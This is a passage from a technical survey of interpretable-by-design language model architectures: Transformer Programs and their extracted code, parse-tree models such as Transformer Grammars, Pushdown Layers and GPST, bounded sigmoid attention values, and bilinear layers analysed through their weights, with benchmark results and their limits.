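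Addition also produced the largest disagreement between a model and its code. At epoch 71 of one training run, the soft model gave the right answer 90.50% of the time, while the program extracted from it was right only 14.16% of the time. The program was scored slightly more leniently, so the difference in scoring can't explain the gap. By the end of the run, when the choices were nearly discrete, the soft model's accuracy had fallen to 56.12%.

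The drop at epoch 71 most likely comes from collapsing the mixtures, since the code directly translates the hard model. But Lee and colleagues give no score for the hard model at that point, so their results don't confirm this. They also don't measure any gap between a hard model and its code.

Results on the double count depended heavily on the random start. With improved training data, the soft models from all five starts peaked above 99.89%, but their final scores were 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. Peak scores therefore didn't reliably predict how accurate the programs would be.

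The results in the table also measure different things. The 57.60% for frequency ranking is for the soft model, the clean results for counting and sorting are for hard models, and the clean result for the double count comes from checks on the program itself. A high score for a soft model is no evidence that the code people would read is correct.

### Finding a mistake in the code

Readable code can make it possible to find errors that a test set misses. In the counting task, the model has to report how often each input value occurs, and one program was right on every example in its test set. A solver, which searches for inputs that violate a rule, then found that the program answered 6 when given seven copies of 4. The code counted the copies correctly, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had 7 as an answer.

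This task has 335,922 possible inputs, each containing one to seven values drawn from six symbols. Only six of them require the answer 7, so a random test will usually miss them all. Lee and colleagues ran a similar model on every input and found 42 errors, all on inputs where one value occurred six or seven times. They added training examples with large counts and retrained from five random starts. All five hard models then answered every input correctly.

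An ordinary network can also go through an exhaustive test of this size, but the code showed why the answer was wrong and therefore what to change. The approach worked less well for sorting, where only one model out of about 30 retraining attempts passed the full test.

Frequency ranking is harder to repair. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the classifier scored 3 slightly above 4 for second place, 15.894 to 15.797. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. A program with better training data returned 4, 1, 1. In that program, a correct count of the 3s lowered the score for 3 and raised the score for 1.

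Both explanations are exact, as a Backpack's shares are, but neither shows why a correct count should have those weights. Correcting one of the weights by hand could make the answer to another input wrong.

### Why longer code is harder to understand

The two ranking programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and each has 96 heads and feed-forward components. Lee and colleagues explained individual mistakes in them but did not recover either ranking algorithm. Most lines are simple, but the programs are hard to follow because one count can both affect the answer directly and feed into later tables, and because different inputs follow different branches. Friedman and colleagues suggest treating a long program as a collection of features to be read one at a time. Descriptions of neurons in an ordinary model offer something similar, but in a Transformer Program the connections between features are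 exact.

The same growth limits automatic checking. For the double count, the solver needed about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens, including the start marker. With eight tokens, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues tested all 279,936 inputs of that length instead.

Recent work on ordinary transformers raises the question of whether the constraints are needed. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small GPT-2-style models without special slots or rules. They rewrote each model as an equivalent program with one variable for every path through the layers, removed the parts that didn't affect the output, and replaced the remaining matrices with simple operations where they could. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character, they reduced the program from 16,201,616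 lines to three.

They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs, a much weaker standard than exact translation. By that measure, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model handled longer inputs than it had seen in training, and on none of the three where no model did. For formal languages, such as nested brackets, it succeeded on nine of the 14 where a model handled longer inputs and on none of the other three.

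This suggests that the length of the program depends largely on what the model has learned. Researchers may be able to recover a short program from an ordinary model, without any constraints, if it has learned a simple algorithm. The code of a Transformer Program that has learned a collection of guesses will record those guesses accurately, however long the code has to be. The constraints ensure that a complete translation always exists, even when it is impractical to read.

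### How far this is from a language model

None of these papers trains a model to predict ordinary text. In the largest experiments with words, the models label or classify single sentences. Lai-Dang and colleagues note that their design has no mechanism for generating variable-length text, and that adding one without losing readability is an open problem.

Vocabulary size is one obstacle. A feed-forward table that reads two variables with 32 values each has 1,024 entries. If each variable could hold any token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the table would have about 2.5 billion. Describing words by several small variables avoids this, but then someone has to interpret the groups of words. A Transformer Program could store "spider" in a slot after reading about an animal that spins webs, but it would have to compute this by combining two variables at a time, and the result would appear in the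 code as a number like 13.

Some computations also need many layers or very large lookup tables. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the architecture requires. Their program for adding two $n$-digit numbers uses $n + 2$ layers, because carries move one step per layer. Their ranking program has only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as the input length raised to the power of the number of symbols. With eight positions and six symbols, the table has about 260,000 entries. Smaller programs may exist, and Lee and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

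Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. The two-step lookup in the "a1b2b2a" example is one candidate, since researchers have found pairs of heads in real language models that do the same thing.

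## Models that build a parse tree over the input tokens

Unlike Transformer Programs, syntactic language models generate ordinary text, and they produce a readable parse tree along with each sentence. The tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Its leaves are the input tokens, so each node covers a known stretch of text. In weight-sparse transformers and Dragon Hatchling, the nodes of the graph are neurons instead.

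For "Fruit flies like a banana", a tree shows whether the model has grouped "fruit flies" together as insects or treated "flies" as the verb. But a tree may have little effect on what the model predicts. Even if it has a large effect, people may not be able to interpret the vector that the model computes for a phrase.

### Writing a tree as a sequence

The clearest case is a design from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, which Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, built by changing what a transformer may attend to. The model writes "The river bank flooded" as

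(S (NP the river bank NP) (VP flooded VP) S)

where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Each symbol is an action: opening a phrase, writing a word, or closing the phrase that the model opened last. The model predicts the actions $a_i$ from left to right, so the probability of a sentence $x$ together with a tree $y$ is

$$p(x, y) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid a_{<i}).$$

The probability of the sentence alone is the sum of its probabilities with each possible tree. There are too many trees to add up, so Sartran and colleagues used 300 candidates from a separate parser (a program that finds the tree of a sentence). Leaving out the other trees makes the model's perplexity look slightly worse than it is. Because each reported probability is a sum over several trees, a single printed tree is only one of the analyses behind it.

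An ordinary transformer can learn from such sequences without any changes. A Transformer Grammar restricts attention so that, once a phrase is closed, later positions can attend only to one vector that stands for the whole phrase, not to the words inside it. The model reads every closing bracket twice to give this vector its own position. The first copy attends only to the phrase and composes its vector, and the second attends to the wider context to predict the next action.

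| Position | Symbol | May attend to | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | (S |
| 1 | (S | 0–1 | (NP |
| 2 | (NP | 0–2 | the |
| 3 | the | 0–3 | river |
| 4 | river | 0–4 | bank |
| 5 | bank | 0–5 | NP) |
| 6 | NP), first copy | 2–6 | nothing |
| 7 | NP), second copy | 0, 1, 6 | (VP |
| 8 | (VP | 0, 1, 6, 8 | flooded |
| 9 | flooded | 0, 1, 6, 8, 9 | VP) |
| 10 | VP), first copy | 8–10 | nothing |
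| 11 | VP), second copy | 0, 1, 6, 10 | S) |
| 12 | S), first copy | 1, 6, 10, 12 | nothing |
| 13 | S), second copy | 0, 12 | nothing |

The model predicts "flooded" at position 8, which can't attend to "river" or "bank". Position 8 gets information about those words only through the vector at position 6. If that vector doesn't encode "river", the model has no basis for assigning "flooded" a higher probability than "collapsed" or "lent".

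The vector at position 6 depends only on its three words and on the labels opened before them. The verb phrase is less cleanly separated, because from the second layer up, the vector at "flooded" already includes something from position 6, and the verb phrase's vector can pick this up. Sartran and colleagues argue that training should discourage such leaks, since later positions can get information about the subject directly from its own vector. This argument is plausible but isn't backed by a measurement. The architecture guarantees which phrase a node belongs to, but the node's vector may also contain information from outside that phrase.

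### The cost of one vector per phrase

Sartran and colleagues compared three kinds of model of the same size, training 100 of each from different random initializations. The first kind processed only words, the second processed words and parse trees with ordinary attention, and the third was the Transformer Grammar. The models for news text had 252 million parameters and were trained on about 40 million words.

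| | Words only | Trees, ordinary attention | Transformer Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, single news sentences | 31.2 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Perplexity, whole news articles | 23.1 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Syntax tests passed | 69.5% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Adding parse trees improved every score. Compared with adding trees alone, also compressing each phrase into one vector raised syntax test scores by 2.3 points, but it increased perplexity slightly on single sentences and by 19% on whole articles. Because the compression also applies to whole sentences, the model can access each earlier sentence in an article only as a single vector.

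The Transformer Grammar also passed more syntax tests than two much larger DeepMind models, Gopher (79.5%) and Chinchilla (79.7%). But both kinds of tree model had an advantage, because their scores rely on candidate trees from an outside parser. Sartran and colleagues explain that the tests become easier when a model gives correct parses most of the weight.

Compared with the tree model with ordinary attention, the Transformer Grammar gave common words about 5% less probability on average and rare words about 42% less. Words that had appeared in an earlier sentence but not in the current one got about 25% less. Word frequency and repetition explain only a few percent of the variation between the two models, but the pattern is what one would expect if phrase vectors lose information about individual words.

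Experiments with probes, which are small models trained to recover a particular fact from a vector, support the same conclusion. The types of a phrase's immediate parts were easy to recover from the Transformer Grammar's phrase vectors. Whether the phrase contained a given word was harder to recover from these vectors than from those of the model trained without trees. Yoshida and Oseki (2022), in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, found a similar pattern in a related design, where grammatical features seemed to pass up into the phrase vectors but features of meaning did not. If so, the vector for "the river bank" is a better guide to the phrase's grammar than to its meaning.

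An older attempt to make phrase vectors easier to read used recurrent networks, which predate transformers. *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (2016) describes a model that assigns attention weights that sum to one across the parts of each phrase, so a person can see which part contributes most to the phrase's vector. Like the weights in a Backpack, these show where a vector's content came from but not what that content is.

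### Training on the wrong trees

If the predictions depend on the tree, training on wrong trees should make them worse. Sartran and colleagues tested this by keeping the words of their training text but moving the brackets, for example by always grouping words from the left or by reversing the structure. Transformer Grammars trained on these trees passed only 52 to 57% of the syntax tests, fewer than the model that saw only words. Their perplexity on held-out sentences rose from 31.5 to between 34 and 49. The perplexity of the tree model with ordinary attention rose less, from 30.9 to between 34 and 39, probably because that model could ignore unhelpful brackets.

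In a Transformer Grammar, the tree determines which earlier positions each position can attend to, so it must have some effect on predictions, and the experiment shows that the effect is large. But each result comes from a model trained on wrong trees from the start. A more direct test would give one trained model each of the two trees for "Fruit flies like a banana" and check whether its predictions for the next sentence change as a person would expect.

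### Pushdown Layers

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also trains on the output of a parser, but lets the tree influence attention without hiding any words. The model keeps a list of each word's depth in the tree so far. After "The dog is", the list reads 1, 1, 0, because "The dog" is already a phrase and "is" still stands alone. When the model predicts "happy", it also selects an earlier phrase for the new word to join, in this case "The dog". It merges "is" with "happy" and then merges the result with "The dog". Each merge adds one to the depth of every word inside it, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 1 and then 2, 2, 2, 2.

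Each layer has a learned vector for every depth and adds it to a word's vector before computing the key. The weight that position $k$ gives to word $j$ is

$$\alpha_{kj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q_k \cdot W_K(h_j + d_{kj})\big),$$

where $q_k$ is the query, $W_K$ the key matrix and $d_{kj}$ the vector for the current depth of word $j$. The tree can make a word more or less likely to receive attention, and training determines how strongly. There are no vectors for phrases at all, so the question of what such a vector means doesn't arise. The list of depths is easy to read, while the word vectors are as mixed as in any transformer.

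Although it uses the tree less strictly, the Pushdown model matched Transformer Grammars on the syntax tests, passing 82.3%, compared with 69.5% for an ordinary transformer. Its perplexity was about the same as the ordinary model's (19.9 against 20.1). On items such as "The author that hurt the senators", where the next word should be "is" rather than "are", the Pushdown model was right nearly 80% of the time and the ordinary model less than 60%. The Pushdown model also gave less attention to the misleading noun, "senators". Its trees agreed with human annotation slightly better than those of the parser that had labelled its training data (an F1 of 95.3 against 94.7).

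### Trees learned from raw text

Both designs need a parser, which is a problem for languages and kinds of text that parsers handle badly. Hu, Ji and colleagues (2024) dropped this requirement in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers*. Their model, GPST, can either write a word and put its vector on a stack, or replace the top two vectors on the stack with a single merged vector.

A separate composition model decides what to merge. For the stretch of text from word $i$ to word $j$, it considers the possible places $k$ to split the stretch in two, merges the vectors of the two halves with a function $f$, and averages the results:

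$$v_{i,j} = \sum_{k} w^{k}_{i,j}\, f(v_{i,k},\, v_{k+1,j}).$$

The weights $w$ come from scores that the model learns while predicting each word from the surrounding text. The model builds a tree by taking the best split of the whole sentence, then of each part, and so on down to single words. The generating model then trains on that tree.

Given the tree, a phrase's vector in GPST depends only on the words in the phrase, a stricter limit than in a Transformer Grammar. But the generating model can attend to all of its earlier states, so the tree doesn't restrict what information it can use.

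GPST scored somewhat higher than GPT-2 models of similar size on a standard set of language understanding tasks (an average of 77.3 against 75.6 for the small versions) and did about as well at writing summaries. On syntax tests, the small GPST scored slightly lower than the small GPT-2, but the medium GPST scored higher than its counterpart (87.2% against 83.0%). GPST took 1.5 to 5 times as long to train. Its trees agreed only moderately with human ones, with F1 scores of 51 to 55 out of a possible 84 or so for binary trees.

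The trees these models learn also vary from one training run to the next. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained GPST three times on the same 100 million tokens of English. One run's trees scored 16 out of 100 for agreement with a trivial scheme that always groups words from the left, and another run's scored 40. Two other designs that learn their own trees were also inconsistent. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes the same problem in a newer method as a "seed lottery", with runs of one model ranging in quality from 0.01 to 1.00.

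A tree that changes between training runs can still accurately record how one model merges its vectors. But it is much weaker evidence about the sentence's grammar, and a reader who learns to interpret one model's trees may have to start again after retraining.

### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

Two systematic comparisons have since weakened the case for hiding a phrase's words from later positions and showing them only a vector for the phrase. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pairs of designs. The two designs in each pair differed only in whether later positions could see inside a finished phrase. Hiding the contents raised perplexity in all eight pairs. In the pair closest to Transformer Grammars, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 22.3, and the quality score for summaries fell from 20.8 to 18.1. Hiding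 improved syntax test results in every pair where phrases always had two parts, but the design closest to Transformer Grammars passed fewer syntax tests with hiding than without.

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to one billion parameters on up to about 100 billion tokens of text. At 500 million parameters, a Transformer Grammar had a perplexity of 15.5 on news articles, compared with 14.0 for a model given only words and 13.9 for one given trees but using ordinary attention. The paper's own version of Pushdown Layers, tested at 100 million parameters, had a much worse perplexity than the words-only model (19.3 against 15.4), so the equal perplexity reported in 2023 was not reproduced in this setting.

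At one billion parameters, they tested only trees with ordinary attention. Brackets make the sequence longer, which gives a model more steps of computation per word, so they also trained models with meaningless "pause" tokens between the words. Over 11 tasks, the best tree model averaged 55.9% and the best pause model 55.8%, compared with 53.2% for words alone. Most of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from the extra steps rather than from grammar. The tree models kept a small lead on syntax. On BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs, their lead over the words-only model was more than ten points at 500 million parameters and about two at one billion. The larger models also trained on far more text, so size alone may not explain the change.

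Ordinary attention gives the best mix of accuracy and speed, but it also lets the model bypass the parse tree, which is a problem for interpretability.

Other successors vary what the tree contains or how it enters the model. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) replaces phrases with links between words and reports better perplexity and syntax scores than phrase-based models. *GiLT* (2026) uses graphs of such links to inform attention. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (2024) uses trees only as implicit guidance during training, so the trained model doesn't produce a tree that can be printed. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) feeds a parser's tree into an existing model through a side path that users can switch off. The switch makes it easy to measure how much the tree matters, but the tree represents the parser's analysis of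 the text rather than the model's.

### Readable structure, unreadable contents

There is strong evidence that these models can produce trees people can read, and good evidence that the trees affect predictions, most clearly in Transformer Grammars. There is little evidence that the phrase vectors are meaningful. Probes show what someone can recover from a vector, which may differ from what the model uses. A better test would replace the vector for "the river bank" with the one for "the savings bank" and check whether "flooded" becomes less likely and "lent" more likely. Success would show that the vector carries what the phrase contributes, but not how that content is encoded or what else the vector contains.

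A parse tree of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has a node for the phrase "the animal that spins webs", which is a natural place for a model to represent "spider". By the time a Transformer Grammar reaches "is", though, it has combined the whole subject into one vector, which has to preserve "legs" and "spider" or already contain the answer. The tree would have the same structure for "the animal that chases mice", because it records how the words group together, while information about spiders is in the model's weights.

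Each tree also covers only one sentence. If the text continues "It took weeks to dry out", a reader connects "It" with the river bank, but neither sentence's tree contains that link. A Transformer Grammar can attend to the first sentence only as a single vector, and the trees would not show whether the model had made the connection.

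## Bounded values and bilinear layers, which change the arithmetic inside a layer

A parse tree shows how a model has grouped the words of a sentence, but the vector for each phrase is still hard to interpret. Two other designs keep the usual transformer layout and change a calculation inside each layer so that people can interpret the numbers. Bounded attention values lie between 0 and 1 and can be read as degrees of "yes". Bilinear layers multiply parts of their input together, and researchers can work out from the weights what each pair of input tokens contributes.

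### Attention values between 0 and 1

Anyone can plot where an attention head reads, since its weights are positive and add up to one. The content it moves is harder to interpret. A number in an ordinary value vector can have any size, and nothing fixes what counts as a lot or as none at all. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, puts one extra function around the values:

$$v_t = \sigma(W_V h_t).$$

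The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each coordinate of $v_t$, which Oskin calls a channel, then represents the answer to a yes-or-no question about position $t$, such as "does this word concern water?". The rest of the head is unchanged, including the unrestricted output matrix $W_O$, and the sigmoid adds no parameters.

Suppose the water channel gives "river" 0.9 and "bank" 0.1, and a head puts weight 0.75 on "river" and 0.25 on "bank". The head outputs the weighted average, 0.7. Two words that each score 0.7 would produce the same number, so a reader needs the attention weights as well as the average.

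A second version of the design combines two questions. It computes two half-length vectors, $a_t = \sigma(W_a h_t)$ and $b_t = \sigma(W_b h_t)$, and multiplies them entry by entry:

$$v_t = \big[\,a_t \odot b_t\,;\ a_t \odot (1-b_t)\,\big].$$

The first half means "A and B", and the second half means "A and not B". If "river" scores 0.9 for "noun" and 0.8 for "water", the results are 0.72 and 0.18. Both scores describe the same position, so a single Boolean value can't express a relation between "river" and "bank".

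None of these values is token-tied, because a head computes them from the residual stream, whereas the Dual-Stream Transformer's frozen mode computes its values from the embeddings. The sigmoid also gives a channel a scale, but what the channel measures, and whether anyone can put that into words, depends on training.

### Two training pressures, and a way around one of them

A channel that stays at 0.5 everywhere satisfies the bound and says nothing about the text. Oskin therefore adds two penalties to the training loss, summed over positions $t$ and channels $c$:

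$$\lambda_s \sum_{t,c} |v_{t,c}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_c \sum_{t,c} v_{t,c}\,(1-v_{t,c}).$$

The sparsity penalty pushes every value towards 0, so a channel turns on only where doing so helps prediction. The crispness penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

On ordinary values, the sparsity penalty would achieve nothing. Training could multiply $W_V$ by 0.01 and $W_O$ by 100:

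$$(100\,W_O)\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,(0.01\,W_V)\,h_{t'} = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,W_V h_{t'}.$$

The head's output stays the same and the penalty falls by 99%, although no channel has become more selective. The sigmoid prevents this, because shrinking $z$ towards 0 moves $\sigma(z)$ towards 0.5. To get a value near 0, training has to make $z$ strongly negative.

The escape may still be partly open, although Oskin considers it closed. When $z$ is well below zero, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $e^z$, so lowering $z$ by a constant shrinks all of a channel's values by about the same factor, and $W_O$ can grow to compensate.

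### The heads that had to write in words

Oskin first tried a more obvious approach, constraining what a head writes instead of what it detects. The constraint tied each head's output to the token embeddings, so that anyone could decode the output as a list of the words it promotes. The heads' values then settled on constants, so each head added the same vector at every position, regardless of the text.

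Oskin explains this by how the model scores candidate words. It compares the final vector with each word's embedding, so a head whose output is made of embeddings raises the scores of particular words almost directly. Early in training, the quickest way to lower the loss is to raise the scores of common words such as "the", which takes no information about the context because the same addition helps everywhere. The gradient therefore pushes the head towards one fixed output that reproduces overall word frequencies.

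An example with a two-word vocabulary shows how much a constant can lower the loss. Suppose "the" makes up 90% of a text and "loan" 10%. A model that gives both words the same probability has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a head adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the score of "the" at every position, the probabilities match the frequencies and the loss falls to 0.33, even though the head uses no information from the context.

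This explains why a head would learn word frequencies first, but not why it would stop there, since using the context would lower the loss further. One likely reason is that the failed design also applied a sigmoid on the output side. Once a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1, its gradient nearly vanishes, so a channel that has become constant is unlikely to recover. Oskin reports no experiment that separates the two causes.

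The failure also doesn't mean that every output people can decode as words will fail. The senses in a Backpack add directly to word scores, and they learned distinct roles. But a Backpack makes its predictions only through its senses, so if they were constant, it could predict words only by their overall frequency. In Oskin's model, other components could supply the context while the tied heads contributed a constant.

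Oskin concludes that a design should restrict what a head detects but not what it writes. This makes the model somewhat less readable, because a person may know that the water channel is on without knowing how it affects the next word.

### How much "selective" measures

Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters on web text, using bounded values in half, three quarters or all of the attention heads. A channel counted as "selective" if, on held-out text, its values had a variance of at least 0.003 and more than half of them lay within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Five designs trained successfully, and 44 to 62% of their channels were selective when one pressure was applied at a time. When both were applied, the share in one Boolean design fell to 38%. The upper layers had the highest shares, at 70 to 95%.

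These tests measure variation and decisiveness, and a channel can have both without meaning anything. A channel can also pass without ever turning on, for example if it is 0 for 60% of tokens and 0.12 for the rest.

The table shows the models in which every head is bounded. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to do without using the earlier sentences.

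| Values | Pressure | Selective channels | Values above 0.9 | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | | | 25.4% | 109 |
| Single question | Sparsity | 44% | 3.3% | 21.4% | 190 |
| Single question | Crispness | 46% | 5.3% | 22.2% | 210 |
| Single question | Both | 59% | 0.1% | 23.1% | 146 |
| Boolean | Sparsity | 60% | 2.2% | 24.7% | 130 |
| Boolean | Crispness | 56% | 12.1% | 23.7% | 144 |
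| Boolean | Both | 54% | 0.9% | 23.7% | 143 |

For single questions, Oskin recommends using both pressures, which gives the highest selective share. But only 0.1% of the values in that model are above 0.9. A channel that switches fully on and off must be on for at least 0.3% of tokens to reach the variance threshold. If all the selective channels worked that way, more than 0.1% of the values would be near 1, so some of these channels must be passing on partial values. Oskin treats similarly low rates in the Boolean heads as a sign that their channels have died.

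To interpret a sample of selective channels, Oskin listed the words that made each one respond most strongly. About half of the channels were easy to interpret. For example, one in layer 6 responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "businesses" and "taxes". One that was harder to interpret responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not". These lists suggest a topic for a channel, but the paper includes no test of whether changing the channel has the effect that topic predicts.

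Oskin describes the quality of the models as on a par with the ordinary one, which is fair for most scores. On BLiMP and a set of school science questions, no bounded model was more than about four percentage points behind. One Boolean model, with half its heads bounded, beat the ordinary model on LAMBADA, but models with every head bounded had 18 to 92% higher perplexity on that test. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between designs mean little. The fully Boolean model did best in an earlier four-layer trial but lost this advantage at 12 layers.

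Training can also be unstable when a layer mixes the two kinds of head. It failed at both depths Oskin tried when nine of the twelve heads in each layer used single-question values, but succeeded when six or all twelve did. In layers 2 and 3 of the failed 12-layer model, most of the bounded channels were stuck at 0 or 1, and the three ordinary heads wrote vectors more than 100 times as large as those from the bounded heads.

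### Bounding the feed-forward layers too

In a companion paper, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) had already built feed-forward layers from the same "and" and "and not" operations. These layers also contain units that track whether, or how often, something has occurred earlier in the text. *Legible-by-Construction* combines them with Boolean attention. After one pass through the training data, the two most readable combined models roughly matched the ordinary model on LAMBADA, with perplexities of 110 and 116. After a second pass, their perplexities fell to 95 and 98, but the ordinary model's fell to 78. Again, there was only one run of each model, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about claiming that the design doesn't hurt performance.

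The combined model also shows that knowing a unit's operation can leave the unit unexplained when its inputs are hard to name. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model continues with "worst". One of the largest contributions comes from a unit that promotes "most", "greatest" and "best". It computes "A and not B", where both A and B respond to determiners, words such as "the" and "my". Oskin doesn't claim to understand why subtracting one determiner detector from another produces superlatives. The label "superlative" comes from the logit lens, a post-hoc tool.

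Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found a second way for channels to die. If a channel has mean $\mu$, its average crispness penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[v^2] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v).$$

The crispness penalty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for a channel that is 1 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest. It is also 0 for a channel stuck at 0, which is an easier state to reach. In a model whose feed-forward layers used only Boolean units, the penalty left just 2% of the feed-forward inputs (the A's and B's) selective, and LAMBADA perplexity rose to 240.

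Oskin fixed this by adding a third penalty on any channel whose variance is below 0.003. After a further change that lets each unit blend in some ordinary behavior, 78% of the feed-forward inputs and 50% of the attention channels were selective. But the new penalty uses the same threshold as the test, so training now directly optimizes for passing the test. Many channels end up just above the threshold, and Oskin warns that the share that pass can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Oskin could match what the feed-forward units write to a nameable category of words for only 38.7% of them, or 65.3% after also trying the tuned lens.

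The same paper has better evidence that bounded units are useful for editing. Oskin edited units to promote a chosen word, then measured how much the predictions changed at positions where those units were inactive. In layers 6 to 8, this side effect was 184 times smaller than with ordinary neurons for the same intended effect, but in the first three layers it was only 1.4 times smaller. The best units to edit were those that turned on rarely and decisively. Units whose output had a recognisable name were, if anything, worse. The bounds therefore seem to help with editing for reasons largely unrelated to whether people understand the unit.

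### Layers that multiply

Bounding a neuron's output doesn't show which tokens produced it. The earlier neuron that computed $\max(0,\ x+y-3)$ had the same problem, since the formula didn't specify how much of the output came from "river" and how much from "bank".

Now suppose the neuron computes $x \cdot y$. The vector at "bank" was (2.5, 1.5), with (2.5, 0) from "bank" and (0, 1.5) from "river", so the neuron outputs 3.75. Multiplying out the brackets gives

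$$(2.5 + 0)(0 + 1.5) = \underbrace{2.5 \cdot 0}_{\text{bank, bank}} + \underbrace{2.5 \cdot 1.5}_{\text{bank, river}} + \underbrace{0 \cdot 0}_{\text{river, bank}} + \underbrace{0 \cdot 1.5}_{\text{river, river}}.$$

The whole 3.75 is attributed to the pair. One can always divide a product among pairs of tokens this way, no matter how many tokens went into the vector.

A bilinear layer consists of such neurons. It computes two sets of weighted sums, multiplies them entry by entry, and applies an output matrix:

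$$y = D\big[(Lx) \odot (Rx)\big].$$

Many current language models already use something similar, called SwiGLU, which passes one of the two factors through a nonlinear function first. A bilinear layer omits that function. Writing out output coordinate $o$ gives

$$y_o = \sum_h D_{oh}\Big(\sum_i L_{hi}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j R_{hj}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} B_{oij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{oij} = \sum_h D_{oh}L_{hi}R_{hj}.$$

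The numbers $B_{oij}$ form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices. Each entry measures how strongly input coordinates $i$ and $j$ together affect output coordinate $o$. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, replacing both $B_{oij}$ and $B_{oji}$ with their average does not change the output.

The tensor for a bilinear layer describes the layer completely and is the same for every text. *TensorLens* (2026) writes a whole ordinary transformer as a tensor whose entries depend on the input, so a researcher has to compute a new one for each text.

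### A table indexed by pairs of tokens

The coordinates $i$, $j$ and $o$ have no meaning of their own, but one can exchange them for tokens. Let $E(a)$ be the embedding of token $a$ and $e_c$ the output vector that scores token $c$. Then

$$T(a, b \to c) = \sum_{o,i,j} e_{c,o}\,B_{oij}\,E(a)_i\,E(b)_j$$

is the amount that the pair $a$, $b$ adds to the score of $c$. If the layer receives $E(\text{bank}) + 0.75\,E(\text{river})$, its contribution to the score of "flooded" is

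$$T(\text{bank},\text{bank}) + 1.5\,T(\text{bank},\text{river}) + 0.5625\,T(\text{river},\text{river}),$$

where each entry is the one for "flooded". As in a Backpack, the table is fixed and only the weights depend on context. A token that arrives through attention has first passed through the head's value and output matrices, so each head needs its own version of the table.

Unlike MemoryLLM's lookup table, this one has an entry for "spins" and "webs" together. It is token-tied, and its entries are meaningful in a limited sense, since each predicts a pair's effect on a particular word.

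In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) read such a table from a one-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. To keep the arithmetic exact, they left out the usual rescaling steps. The entries that pair a token with itself, added to the direct path from embedding to output, show which words tend to follow which. After "girl", the highest-scoring next words were "named", "who" and "nodded". For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest entries for one head paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", with a comma or colon. The researchers could see what this head contributes without running the model on any text.

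However, the researchers knew where to look in the table, which has about 69 billion entries for each head even with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. Some of the large entries were for strange pairs of tokens, which the researchers attributed to noise or to the layer's limited size. An entry also shows only what a pair would do if both tokens reached the layer, which depends on the attention weights.

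### Finding patterns in larger models

In deeper layers the inputs are no longer embeddings, and a table indexed by tokens doesn't apply directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead choose an output direction of interest and collect the tensor's entries for it into a symmetric matrix $Q$. Standard linear algebra then splits the layer's output in that direction into separate squares:

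$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvectors $v_i$ are directions in the layer's input, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ show how much each one matters. For the neuron that multiplies $x$ and $y$, the split is

$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2,$$

which on (2.5, 1.5) gives 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. If either coordinate is zero, the two squares cancel. One positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size are therefore what one would expect if the layer requires two things to be present together.

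Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories, where it helps reverse sentiment after words such as "not" and "never". The two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both corresponding directions about equally, so their effects cancelled out, but adding a negation made the positive effect larger than the negative one. Just these two directions predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say that they cherry-picked this example.

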